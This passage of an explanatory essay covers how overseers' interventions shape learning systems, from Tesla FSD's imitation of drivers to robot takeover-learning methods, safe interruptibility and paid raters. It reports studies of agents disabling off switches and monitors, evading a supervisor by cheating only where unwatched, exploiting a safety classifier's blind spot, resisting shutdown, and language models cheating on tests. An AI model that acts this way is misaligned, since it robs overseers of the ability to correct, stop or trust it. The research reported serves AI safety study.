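The violations also do not closely match the labelling instructions. The former workers talked about signs that forbid turning on red or making a U-turn, but the most common reports to NHTSA concern cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. Few people habitually do either, so imitation of ordinary drivers is not an obvious explanation. Some complainants say that FSD failed to detect or display the colour of the light correctly, which would be a perception error. The repeated incidents at Joppa suggest that something about that intersection caused the software to make errors.

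A better test would compare how often FSD turns on red where a sign forbids it and where there is no sign, using versions trained before and after a change in the labelling instructions. Tesla probably has the data to do this, but outsiders do not.

### The case for driving like other people

Tesla states in its *Article 39* evidence that the neural network at the core of FSD learns to imitate "high quality and safe driving from humans", and that the network's understanding of traffic rules and signals emerges from this. The company argues that regulations written for software that follows fixed rules do not fit such a system. It has asked European regulators to let FSD exceed the detected speed limit in certain cases to match surrounding traffic.

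There is a reasonable argument for this. If everyone on a road is driving at 60 mph and one car keeps to the limit of 50, the drivers behind it have to brake or change lanes, which carries some risk. A developer that removed every technical violation from its training data might end up with a car that other drivers find hard to predict, because they expect it to drive as they would.

The argument is strongest for speed in moving traffic. It is much weaker for a "No Turn on Red" sign, because a car that waits there usually delays the drivers behind it by a minute at most. Such signs often mark places where drivers cannot see oncoming traffic well or where many people cross on foot, so a driver who turns anyway may endanger someone even if drivers normally turn there.

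Tesla supports its request with 708 randomly selected European driving samples in which FSD exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, FSD drove no faster than the median speed of the surrounding traffic. This is good evidence that FSD matches other drivers, but it cannot show whether those drivers were going too fast.

Crash rates would be a more independent measure. Tesla reports that cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions, depending on the type of road, than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It acknowledges that the comparison does not control for weather, time of day, traffic density or the difficulty of the situation, and that drivers may choose FSD in easier conditions. The figures also reflect FSD supervised by a human who catches some of its mistakes, so they do not isolate the effect of any habit the software has learned.

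Tesla's robotaxis have no customer behind the wheel to catch those mistakes. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that on 9 October 2026 the agency began to review a petition alleging that the robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to video footage, and the file lists no crashes. NHTSA has to decide whether the evidence justifies a full investigation. The speed of surrounding traffic would be a poor defence, because school-zone limits exist to slow drivers whose usual speed is too fast when children are nearby.

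## Robots that learn from human takeovers

Former Tesla employees say engineers studied test drivers' takeovers to diagnose faults. Many robotics researchers instead train robots directly on human takeovers. They publish their algorithms, so outsiders can see which assumptions about the overseer each algorithm relies on.

Takeovers and non-intervention are both ambiguous, and four well-known methods interpret them differently. All four learn from takeovers, whereas some safety researchers have tried to design learners that ignore interventions.

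### Who is in control

The behaviour of a supervised robot is a mixture of what the robot would do and what the person would do. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write it as

π′(a) = g · π_h(a) + (1 − g) · π_θ(a).

Here π_θ(a) is the probability that the robot's policy chooses action a, π_h(a) is the probability that the person would choose it, and g is the probability that the person intervenes. Suppose a robot acting alone knocks a mug over in 40% of attempts. A person who never knocks it over intervenes in 75% of attempts, regardless of what the robot is about to do. The mug then falls in only 10% of attempts (0.25 × 0.40), although the robot's policy is no better.

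*HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) uses a simpler version in which g is 1 when the person judges the situation unsafe and 0 otherwise. *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) uses a similar yes-or-no switch.

The person affects the training data through both their corrections (π_h) and their decisions about when to take over (g). Their skill determines how good the corrections are, and their timing determines which situations the robot gets into. These abilities are separate, so someone may spot every mistake immediately and still be clumsy with the controller.

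### Copying the correction

HG-DAgger is a variant of an older method, DAgger, which asks an expert for the right action in every situation the robot reaches. DAgger can also switch control between expert and robot at random from one moment to the next. Kelly and colleagues argue that people steer worse under these conditions, because the car does not respond to the wheel as they expect. HG-DAgger therefore gives the person full control for as long as they want it:

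1. Developers train a first policy on complete demonstrations.
2. The robot acts on its own until the person sees that it has entered an unsafe situation. The person takes over, guides it back to safety and returns control.
3. The algorithm adds the person's actions during the takeover to the training data and leaves out the robot's.
4. Developers retrain the policy on all the data so far and repeat the process.

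The researchers tested three policies on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger policy had one collision and left the road once, while a policy trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. These counts are small and come from five arrangements of obstacles.

The expert who taught the policy in this test used a second steering wheel while a separate safety driver monitored the car, so the expert was not the last safeguard against a real crash.

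HG-DAgger assumes that the person recognises unsafe situations and that their corrections are good enough to copy. It uses the timing of takeovers to estimate risk, but not to train the policy. The policy consists of several neural networks, and the algorithm measures doubt by how much they disagree. It sets a risk threshold at the average doubt at the moments when the person took over, and treats anything above it as risky. In simulation, cars that started below the threshold collided about a twelfth as often as cars that started above it. When the researchers tripled the threshold, the algorithm classified dangerous parts of the road as safe. An overseer who habitually takes over late could also raise the threshold.

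### Treating non-intervention as good enough

*Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) shows that a robot that learns only from human corrections can copy the person's recoveries perfectly and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding situations that require them.

EIL learns from the robot's own actions as well as the person's. It labels the robot's last few actions before a takeover as bad and all the earlier ones as good enough. It then learns a score for each action in each situation, where lower is better. Good-enough actions must score no higher than a fixed threshold, bad actions must score above it, and the person's action during a takeover must score lower than any alternative. The robot always picks the action with the lowest score.

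In a test with a one-tenth-scale car on a sharp corner, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions after 223 steps of human driving, while EIL needed 311. But the HG-DAgger car weaved jerkily because most of its examples were abrupt recoveries. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for EIL and 0.0114 for the human driver.

EIL assumes that the person takes over as soon as the robot's behaviour stops being good enough, and not before. Spencer and colleagues tested other habits with a simulated overseer. An overseer that stepped in too readily kept the robot out of situations it could have learned from, and so had to drive more. One that rarely stepped in corrected the robot too little for it to learn. In a racing game, another simulated overseer judged similar-looking situations inconsistently, which limited how good the policy could become. A person trained to step in consistently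 supervised the physical car, so we can learn little about ordinary users from that test.

Someone also has to choose how many steps before a takeover to label as bad. Peng and colleagues criticize the need to tune this number carefully. Spencer and colleagues had earlier argued that a poor choice degrades EIL only gradually, at worst to about the level of HG-DAgger.

### Turning a takeover into a penalty

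Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) observe in *RLIF* that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. They give the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid getting that close.

RLIF gives the robot a reward of −1 for its last step before a takeover and 0 for every other step. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to act in ways that lead to fewer takeovers. The person's corrections no longer have to be good, but the takeovers must be well timed, because RLIF assumes that people are more likely to step in when the robot acts badly.

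Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated overseers whose judgement could be much better than their skill. One overseer could make a simulated two-legged robot walk only about 20% as well as an expert could. On a scale where 100 is the expert's level, RLIF scored 103 by learning from that overseer's well-timed takeovers, while HG-DAgger copied the poor walking and scored 12. When the takeovers came at random moments, RLIF scored only 19. With a real operator and robot arm, RLIF took about 20 minutes to learn to insert a peg in every test.

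The researchers also prove a limit on how far an RLIF policy can fall short of the best possible one. The shortfall is at most

min(J, K) + δε / (1 − γ).

J is the shortfall of the policy the overseer uses as a standard for judging the robot, and K is the shortfall of the overseer's own actions. Only the smaller of the two matters. δ is how much worse the robot's action must be before the overseer reacts, and ε reflects how often the learned policy chooses differently from the overseer or their standard. γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a later reward once for each step of delay. If γ is 0.95, dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the last term by 20, so the guarantee weakens quickly when the overseer is tolerant. The proof also requires the overseer to follow the intervention rule more than half the time.

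### Modelling the decision to step in

A person may let a mistake pass because stopping it is too much trouble. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, build this into their method. They imagine a household robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a worktop. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, because more is at stake. Their decision also depends on what they expect the robot to do next and how much effort a takeover requires. In simplified form, the probability of a takeover is

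Φ(Q_person − Q_robot − c).

Q_person is the value of what the person would do, Q_robot is the value of what the person expects the robot to do, and c is the effort of taking over. The function Φ converts the result to a probability, and a result of 0 gives 50%. If the person's action is better by 2 points and the effort is 1, the probability of a takeover is about 84%. If an awkward controller raises the effort to 3, the probability falls to about 16%, although the robot's mistake is the same. An algorithm that ignored the effort could wrongly count many of the missing takeovers as approval.

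MILE trains two networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for the person's expectations of the robot. It adjusts them until the predicted takeovers match the recorded ones, and it also trains the policy to copy the person's corrections. In a study with ten participants and a real robot arm, its model predicted takeovers better than an ordinary neural network or a baseline that always predicted no takeover. In a separate experiment, the robot learned to fit a block through a matching hole in 80% of attempts after four rounds of training.

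The method assumes that people can predict fairly accurately what the robot will do and that they decide based on the current moment. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that people may instead wait to see whether a failure is recoverable, much as Tesla told some of its test drivers to do.

### One late takeover under each method

Suppose a robot car makes a mistake at step 0 and starts to drift towards a kerb. The person notices late and takes over at step 16, so the robot's last action is at step 15. The table uses a discount factor of 0.95 for RLIF and a window of 15 bad steps for EIL, the same window Spencer and colleagues used for their car.

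| Method | The mistake (step 0) | The drift (steps 1 to 15) | The person's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Not used | Not used | Copied |
| EIL | Good enough | Bad | Copied |
| RLIF | Charged −0.46 | Charged −0.49, rising to −1 at step 15 | No penalty |
| MILE | Probably tolerable | Probably tolerable | Copied, and a sign that the robot was about to do much worse than the person |

RLIF assigns the mistake a penalty of −0.95¹⁵, or about −0.46. If the person had taken over at step 2, the full penalty would have fallen on step 1, and the mistake would have received −0.95. The late takeover roughly halves the signal against the action that caused the problem. It also puts the largest penalty on step 15, when the robot may already have been steering back.

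RLIF can still learn to avoid the mistake, because a penalty of −0.46 is worse than the zero it gets for an action that leads to no takeover. But it may need more examples to learn from the weaker signal. A discount factor of 0.99 would help, because the penalty would then be −0.86. With EIL, however, the late takeover puts the mistake just outside the 15-step window, so EIL labels the mistake as good enough.

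### When people step in

Luo and colleagues, like Korkmaz and Bıyık, ran their main simulations with artificial overseers that stepped in roughly the way each method assumes people do. This is a fair test of the algorithms, but it cannot show whether real people behave that way.

In a study of this question reported by Teegavarapu and colleagues in November 2026, eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely each supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three object-handling tasks. The 24 runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 recorded steps, and people controlled the arm for about 40,000 of those steps. For comparison, the researchers trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with a value function that estimates how close any situation is to success.

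If people react to individual bad actions, as RLIF's artificial overseers do, the robot's actions should look worse just before takeovers than at other times. The researchers found almost no difference. Recent progress did differ, however. In the steps before a takeover, the estimated value had usually levelled off or fallen, which suggests that people step in when the robot gets stuck. The pattern held for every participant and every task.

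The researchers turned this into a simple model of an overseer who compares the current value with the value nine steps earlier. On takeovers that were not used to build it, the model identified 61%, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct. A rule based on bad actions identified 45%, and 11% of its predictions were correct. Progress therefore predicts takeovers better than bad actions do, but it still leaves most of their timing unexplained.

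The result may also partly reflect what the participants were trying to do. In the procedure the paper describes, they stepped in when they judged the robot to be failing or "making insufficient progress". If they were told to do this, it is not surprising that they stepped in when progress stalled.

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, found a similar pattern in a larger group of 120 people, who made 876 corrections while supervising a real robot arm. Wang and Fitzgerald trained a model on the assumption that the robot's behaviour looks steadily worse to a person until they step in. The model predicted the time to the next takeover better than an adapted version of MILE, with an average error of about 0.9 seconds in one set of runs. Shuffling the order of the earlier steps made the predictions worse for five of the six models tested,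 so the sequence leading up to a takeover seems to matter.

Wang and Fitzgerald left out corrections in the last tenth of the robot's planned movement. According to *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), many people wait until the end of the task to intervene. Wang and Fitzgerald's result may therefore not apply to the takeovers that come latest in a task, which are the most likely to mislead a training method.

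If people do take over because progress has stalled, a takeover is evidence that something went wrong in the last several steps, but it doesn't show which step was at fault. This fits EIL, which treats a window of steps before the takeover as bad, better than RLIF, which penalizes the last step.

The choice of artificial overseer also affects which method looks best. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that HG-DAgger did comparatively well with an overseer that reacts to bad actions, while another method improved when takeovers came at random. Six methods ranked in the same order with their progress-based overseer as in an experiment with four real people.

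### How good the corrections are

The same study measured how well people controlled the robot after taking over. The researchers estimated how many steps the robot would need to finish the task after a given action, then divided this by the number it would need after the best action, so a perfect action scores 1. Planned demonstrations averaged 1.91 and takeovers averaged 3.16. If the best action would leave the robot 20 steps from its goal, an action with the average demonstration score would leave it about 38 steps away, and one with the average takeover score about 63.

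The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. In about 30% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than it was when the person stepped in.

The takeovers were still of some use, since on average people's actions were better than the robot's more than half the time. People can also only take over from wherever the robot has got stuck, whereas a demonstration begins from a normal starting position. The controls were limited too. Participants could move, open and close the robot's hand, but not rotate it.

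Sometimes the person and the robot have different plans. For example, a person might repeatedly guide the robot to pick up an object from the left when it was learning to pick it up from the right. Both approaches can work, but a robot that copies these corrections may mix the two.

The sample was small, with only eight people, all of whom had used similar controls before. Their actions were also scored against a learned reference policy, which gets a perfect 1 by definition, and its value function may underrate approaches that the policy rarely tried. Somebody who picks up the object from the unfamiliar side could then get a bad score for a good action. Comparing takeovers with demonstrations is somewhat safer, because both are scored the same way. But takeovers happen in unusual situations, where the value function is probably least reliable.

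### Rewarding the correction but not the mistake

Teegavarapu and colleagues concluded that a robot should treat corrections as suggestions about what to try. Their method, Q-OIL, gives the robot a small bonus for each step under human control, on top of its reward for completing the task.

A simple bonus for each step of a human takeover could backfire, because reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it. Suppose the reward for finishing a task is 1, the bonus is 0.1 per takeover step and the discount factor is 0.95. A 20-step takeover is then worth about 1.28 in bonuses, so the robot's last action before the takeover gets credit for about 1.22. The robot would learn that getting stuck, which brings a person to help, earns more reward than finishing the task.

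Q-OIL avoids this with two separate value estimates. The task estimate includes only the rewards for completing the task. The robot chooses its actions using an optimistic estimate, which it calculates as

task reward now + bonus now + γ × task estimate of the next situation.

The last term contains no bonuses, so a bonus counts only for the step that earned it. In the example, each of the person's actions gets its 0.1, while the action that provoked the takeover gets nothing. The robot also copies the person's actions to a limited extent, and the bonus has less influence as takeovers become rarer.

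To test the design, the researchers merged the two estimates into one. Success then fell as they increased the bonus, while the full version of Q-OIL remained stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5.

In the experiment with four real people, two simulated tasks and 48 runs, Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed fewer interventions than the existing methods. RLIF failed to learn in the time available. On a physical robot arm, Q-OIL's success rates were 10–50% higher than those of the other methods at putting a pen in a bowl, unbuttoning a shirt and inserting a peg. It also required almost 30% less human effort, but a single person did all the supervising.

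The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a large pretrained model that controlled two robot arms. They compared Q-OIL with the strongest alternative from their earlier tests, which combined reinforcement learning with copying the corrections.

| Task | Measure | Q-OIL | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting a bottle in a backpack pocket | Success | 50% | 0% |
| | Training steps under human control | 18.1% | 25.2% |
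| Pouring coffee beans from a test tube | Success | 70% | 30% |
| | Training steps under human control | 10.7% | 23.8% |

The coffee results come from only ten attempts per method, so the difference is seven successes against three.

With perfect simulated corrections, imitation methods such as HG-DAgger were competitive with Q-OIL. Q-OIL's lead was greatest when the corrections were poor. Its advantage therefore depends on how good real overseers' corrections are, which makes the human study's small sample a more serious limitation.

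### Humanoid robots and the awkward first moments

Taking over a humanoid robot is harder than taking over a robot arm, because the operator has to control a whole body and two hands with many joints. In *ROVE*, published in June 2026, two people share the work. A supervisor watches the robot and pauses it when failure seems close. An operator with a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment then matches the robot's pose as closely as possible, and the supervisor hands over control to the operator.

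Even skilled operators often begin a takeover badly, hesitating, pulling the robot's hand back or taking time to get used to its position. The researchers therefore divide each episode into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage in which the operator adjusts to the robot, and a recovery stage in which the task moves forward again.

ROVE subtracts 500 points at the end of the adaptation stage and one point at most other steps. The value of each step depends on the points that follow it. The robot's failing attempt and the operator's hesitation therefore get low values because they come before the penalty, while the recovery comes after it and gets a high value. ROVE also gives more weight to the better outcomes in its data, because averaging successful recoveries with clumsy ones would make a situation look worse than it is. The robot then learns to favour actions with high estimated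 values.

With ROVE, success rose over three rounds of training from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster. HG-DAgger, which copied everything the operator did, performed worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and the robot often hesitated the way the operators had. That hesitation is unusually direct evidence of a model learning an overseer's habit.

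The position of the penalty may also matter. With otherwise identical settings, the robot erased the whiteboard in 65% of trials when the penalty came after the adaptation stage and in 50% when it came at the start of the takeover. But each version had only 20 trials, so the difference is just three successes.

### Leaving most takeovers to software

Another way to deal with uneven human corrections is to use fewer of them. *UniIntervene++*, published in October 2026, describes a program that learns when to step in. The program can let the robot's policy continue, steer the robot back towards a path from a successful demonstration, or run a routine built from preset movements. It also periodically lets the policy run without help to check how much the policy has improved.

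Across five tasks with a real robot arm, the system had an average human intervention rate of 0.77%, compared with 54.03% for an established method that relies on an operator for corrections. It also succeeded more often (89.67% against 83.67%). A person can still take over for safety, and the system still adds those takeovers to its training data.

With so few takeovers, a clumsy or badly timed one has less influence on the policy, although the demonstrations that the automatic corrections are based on may have their own faults. But the person's job as a safeguard becomes harder because they have to stay alert while watching a robot that rarely needs them, much like the operator in Tempe.

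## Interruptible agents: keeping interventions out of learning

The robots in the previous section learn from takeovers, either by copying them or by treating them as penalties. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong instead proposed an agent (a system that chooses actions to earn reward) that obeys its overseer's interventions but does not learn from them. They worried that an agent that loses reward whenever somebody stops it might learn to disable its stop button.

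"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or fetch boxes from outside. Fetching matters more, so it earns a higher reward. But it rains half the time, and then the operator has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. The robot earns nothing on those trips, so it learns to stay in and sort boxes, which the operator never meant to teach it.

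### Interruption as a forced choice

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour, not as an event in the world around it. To the learning algorithm, it looks as if the robot decided to stop. The agent's behaviour is then a mixture like that of the supervised robot in the previous section, with θI in place of g:

π′(a) = θI · π_INT(a) + (1 − θI) · π(a).

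Here π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the interruption policy, which might be "stop moving" or "step away from the cliff". In the simplest case, I is 1 when the operator has pressed the button and 0 otherwise, and θ is the probability that the agent obeys when the button is pressed.

An agent is safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it still learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that nobody will interrupt it again. Formally, for every I and every interruption policy, there must be a schedule on which θ rises to 1 and, with probability 1,

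V*(h) − V_π(h) → 0

as the history h grows longer. The history includes the interruptions. V* is the reward that the best possible policy could expect from that point on if left alone, and V_π is what the agent's learned policy could expect. A weaker version of the definition requires only the average gap to shrink to zero.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step, they move the estimate part of the way towards a target:

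- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′)
- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a)

In both, r is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is the discount factor. Sarsa uses a′, the action the agent takes next. Q-learning uses whichever next action has the highest estimate, even if the agent does something else.

Suppose sorting is worth 6, bringing in a box is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. (These are Orseau and Armstrong's rewards multiplied by ten, without discounting.) Stepping outside earns no reward, so its value depends on what happens next. The operator stops the robot on half of its trips, so Sarsa's estimate settles at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Q-learning's estimate is 10 because it uses the value of the best next action, which is carrying the box even when the operator prevents it.

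| | Sarsa | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Value of sorting indoors | 6 | 6 |
| Value of going outside | 5 | 10 |
| What the robot learns to do | Stay in | Go out |

For example, if both algorithms start with an estimate of 10 for going outside and each moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards its target, a single stopped trip lowers Sarsa's estimate to 9 and leaves Q-learning's at 10.

Sarsa is easy to repair. Orseau and Armstrong's Safe Sarsa replaces a′ with an action drawn from the agent's own policy, one the agent might have taken without the interruption.

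Q-learning keeps interruptions out of what it learns only if the log records the action the operator forced. If the operator stops the robot but the log records that the robot tried to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning will lower the value of carrying to 5, and the robot will stay inside.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) includes a simulated test of this problem. The agent had to cross a tile where it had a 50% chance of getting stuck until the end of the attempt, but it could take a detour to press a button that disabled the interruption. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its own current behaviour, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, ignored it, but the researchers first had to change Rainbow's code so that it learned from the action it was forced to take instead of the one it had proposed. A2C is a policy-gradient method, a family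 that developers commonly use for RLHF.

### What the theorem requires

Orseau and Armstrong's proof for Q-learning requires a world with a finite number of situations, where the agent can get from any situation to any other. Rewards must stay within fixed limits. The learning rate must shrink slowly enough for the agent to keep learning but fast enough for its estimates to settle. The agent must never stop trying every action in every situation, although it experiments less often as it comes to favour the best action.

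Interruptions can get in the way of that last condition. In the warehouse the robot completes half of its trips, so it can still learn what a box is worth. But if the operator stopped it at the door every time, it would never find out. The theorem therefore lets the agent ignore some stops. On one schedule that satisfies it, the probability of obeying is

θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where n is the number of times the agent has been in that situation and c′ is a constant between 0 and 1. If c′ is 1, the agent ignores one stop in ten on its hundredth visit and one in a hundred on its ten-thousandth. A smaller constant makes it more obedient but also slows its exploration.

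This is awkward for a safety mechanism, because *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as the ability of human operators to stop an agent safely "at any point", through mechanisms that it cannot tamper with. A developer could make every stop work, but the agent may then never learn what lies beyond the places where people always stop it. The slow schedule allows for an operator who tries to interrupt at every step. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) expect a faster schedule to be enough in practice.

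*Enter the Matrix* (2017) also criticises the slow schedule and suggests showing the interrupted agent a simulated world in which it continues its task and earns its reward. While the operator carried the warehouse robot inside, the robot would see itself delivering its box. This needs a convincing simulation of whatever the agent was doing, which is much easier for a warehouse than for a busy street.

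### Why deleting the interrupted attempts can backfire

An apparently simpler option is to discard every interrupted attempt. In the driving experiment by Kendall and colleagues, the safety driver had an "undo" command that did this when another motorist needed the road. Deletion was fairly safe there because the other motorist's arrival had nothing to do with how well the car was driving.

But people often interrupt because something is going badly. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example, presented here in round numbers. Route A yields a reward of 8 half the time and leads to a dead end with a reward of 0 the other half, so it averages 4. Route B always yields 6. If the operator interrupts the robot at every dead end and the developers delete those attempts, route A appears to yield 8 every time. The robot then chooses route A and ends up at the dead end more often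 than before.

El Mhamdi and colleagues show that deletion can work under narrower conditions. They imagine two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Adam, in front, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars. He does not brake when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though Bob has never interrupted it.

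The researchers prove that Q-learning agents that observe only their own actions can fail in this way, even if each would be safely interruptible alone. The agents are safely interruptible together if each one receives a signal whenever any of them is interrupted, and all of them discard that step. This works because, in the researchers' model, the decision to interrupt does not depend on the action's outcome, whereas the operator at the dead end reacts to the bad result.

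### A classifier that copies the overseer

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) describes a scheme that uses interventions as training data. A human overseer watches an agent play a video game and blocks any action that would cause a catastrophe, meaning an outcome the overseer would never accept, even early in training. The agent takes a safe action instead and receives a penalty. A classifier called the Blocker then learns to imitate the overseer's decisions from the log of blocked and permitted actions. Once the Blocker does well on held-out examples, it permanently replaces the overseer.

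Two of the researchers acted as overseers for about four and a half hours per game, with the games slowed down so they could react. Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own barriers | None |
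| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | One death per 10,000 frames, compared with one per 200 without oversight |

The researchers chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the overseers needed no skill at the games. Many road accidents cannot be avoided that late.

Road Runner was harder because the agent gained from dying. If it died at the right moment, it could replay part of the first level, where points were easier to earn. An early Blocker prevented most of these deaths until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The agent then learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker failed to detect the danger. The death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight.

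The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker. After retraining, the death rate fell by a factor of 20. The Blocker had therefore learned the overseers' mistakes and repeated them for as long as it was in charge. This is one comparison in one game, and retraining a neural network can change its behaviour for other reasons, but a 20-fold drop is hard to attribute to chance. The researchers also cleaned the Space Invaders labels by hand, partly by looking at frames where the Blocker's output differed from the overseer's label. Finding an overseer's lapses this way takes little effort, but it will miss any that the Blocker has learned to copy.

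When the researchers stopped blocking catastrophic actions but continued to penalise them, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes, so a person or an automated system had to keep blocking. In Pong, an agent that had already mastered the game sometimes returned to a 30% chance of choosing a catastrophic action, because further training had overwritten what it had learned.

The overseers' workload also grows as the agent improves. Saunders and colleagues calculate it as

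time per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, the overseer needed about 4.4 hours to collect 120 examples of attempted catastrophes (0.8 seconds per frame × 166 frames per attempt × 120 attempts). An agent that already avoided most catastrophes would attempt one only about every 100,000 frames, so the overseer would need about 110 days to collect the same number.

The Blocker also stopped learning when the overseers left, so it could not adapt to new strategies the agent discovered afterward. *UniIntervene++* addresses this by training its intervention program alongside the robot's policy.

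### What each design gives up

Under Orseau and Armstrong's conditions, an operator who stops the robot too often, too late or for bad reasons does no lasting damage to what it learns. But the robot also learns nothing from stops made for good reasons. If rain ruins its electronics and the reward does not reflect this, a Q-learning robot will keep going out in the rain, and somebody will have to fetch it each time. Orseau and Armstrong can accept this because they assume the designers have already chosen the right reward. If the reward is wrong, the operator's stops may be the best evidence of what it leaves out.

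Saunders and colleagues use the overseer's interventions to train a Blocker, a model that learns which actions to block. They never had to write a rule about shooting barriers because the Blocker learned it from what they blocked, but it also learned from what they failed to block. Developers have reason to prefer safe interruptibility if they trust the reward more than the overseer, and a Blocker if they trust the overseer more. The choice is hardest when neither is reliable, as when a tired safety driver oversees a car whose reward barely accounts for pedestrians.

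Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found a further drawback of ignoring interruptions. They extended the Q-learning result to anything that changes an agent's actions, including damage to the agent itself. In one test, the agent could pick up a bottle of whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Agents trained with Q-learning drank the whisky but left their off switch alone, while those trained with ordinary Sarsa avoided the whisky but disabled the off switch. Neither algorithm distinguished between changes made by an overseer and changes caused by the whisky.

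Ignoring the overseer can also make an agent easier to supervise. In another test by Langlois and Everitt, agents could earn extra reward by cheating, both in a simulation and in a real task that offered more reward. Before allowing the real task, a supervisor ran the agent's policy in the simulation and aborted the task if the policy cheated there. Q-learning cheated in both places, so the supervisor caught it every time. Ordinary Sarsa chose the simulation, which had no supervisor. An evolution strategy, a method that tries out many policies and keeps those with the highest total reward, cheated only in the real task. It earned the most reward, and the supervisor did not detect the cheating. Q-learning did badly by comparison, but its cheating revealed the flaw in the reward to the supervisor.

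### Agents that can see the interruption coming

In *Interruptibility*, an entry on the website Arbital, Yudkowsky (2017) argues that Orseau and Armstrong's approach changes only what happens after an actual interruption. An advanced AI might work out in advance that it cannot achieve its goal if somebody switches it off, and so resist the first attempt. It would also have no reason to preserve the code that makes it interruptible.

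Orseau and Armstrong prove the weaker form of safe interruptibility for one kind of planner, an idealised agent that nobody could build because it would need unlimited computation. It goes through a list of possible worlds, plans for the first one that fits everything it has seen, and sometimes explores at random. Their framework treats interruptions as part of the agent rather than part of the world. The agent therefore plans as if it will always carry out the actions it chooses, so it does not resist the off switch.

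Hudson (2025) similarly argues in *Corrigibility Transformation* that the result holds only if the agent's model of the world includes neither the agent nor the shutdown signal. Yudkowsky's objection therefore still applies to any system that can reason about its own shutdown, which a language model can do if someone tells it about the procedure.

Hudson proposes a different reward for such systems. Suppose a direct route to a goal is worth 10 if the agent refuses all shutdown requests and 5 if it accepts them. A detour to disable the requests is worth 8. The agent will take the direct route and refuse requests, or take the detour if its designers forbid refusal. Hudson instead scores each route as if the agent had refused every request, then adds a small bonus for accepting them. With a bonus of 0.1, the direct route scores 10.1 if the agent accepts requests and 10 if it refuses, while the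 detour scores at most 8.1. The agent now does best by taking the direct route and accepting shutdown requests.

Hudson tested the idea by giving three language models this kind of goal in their instructions, without training them on it. The models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if their reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. When the models had the ordinary goal and knew they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73.4% of attempts. With the new goal, they disabled it in 1.0%. They still cheated in 92.2% of attempts, because the new goal gave them a reason to accept shutdown but not to stop cheating.

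## Paid raters: how fatigue and stress enter the reward

Orseau and Armstrong start from a ready-made reward, but nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, so chatbot developers train a reward model on paid raters' choices. Anything that regularly sways those choices, including how tired or upset the raters were, can then become part of the reward.

### A rater's working day

In a typical task, a rater reads a question and two answers side by side, then picks the better one. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a version with five options, from "A much better" to "B much better". Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the datasets open to researchers often include the time of each choice, but rarely how long the rater had been working or what they had read beforehand.

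Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports a survey of 160 US data workers, whose jobs included much besides comparing answers. Their median pay was $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Among those given an estimated time for each task, more than half felt it was often too short for accurate work. A union helped run the survey, so unhappy workers may have been more likely to answer.

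According to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, the best-paying platform on 4 December 2026 typically advertised more than four times the hourly rate of the worst-paying one for the same kind of work.

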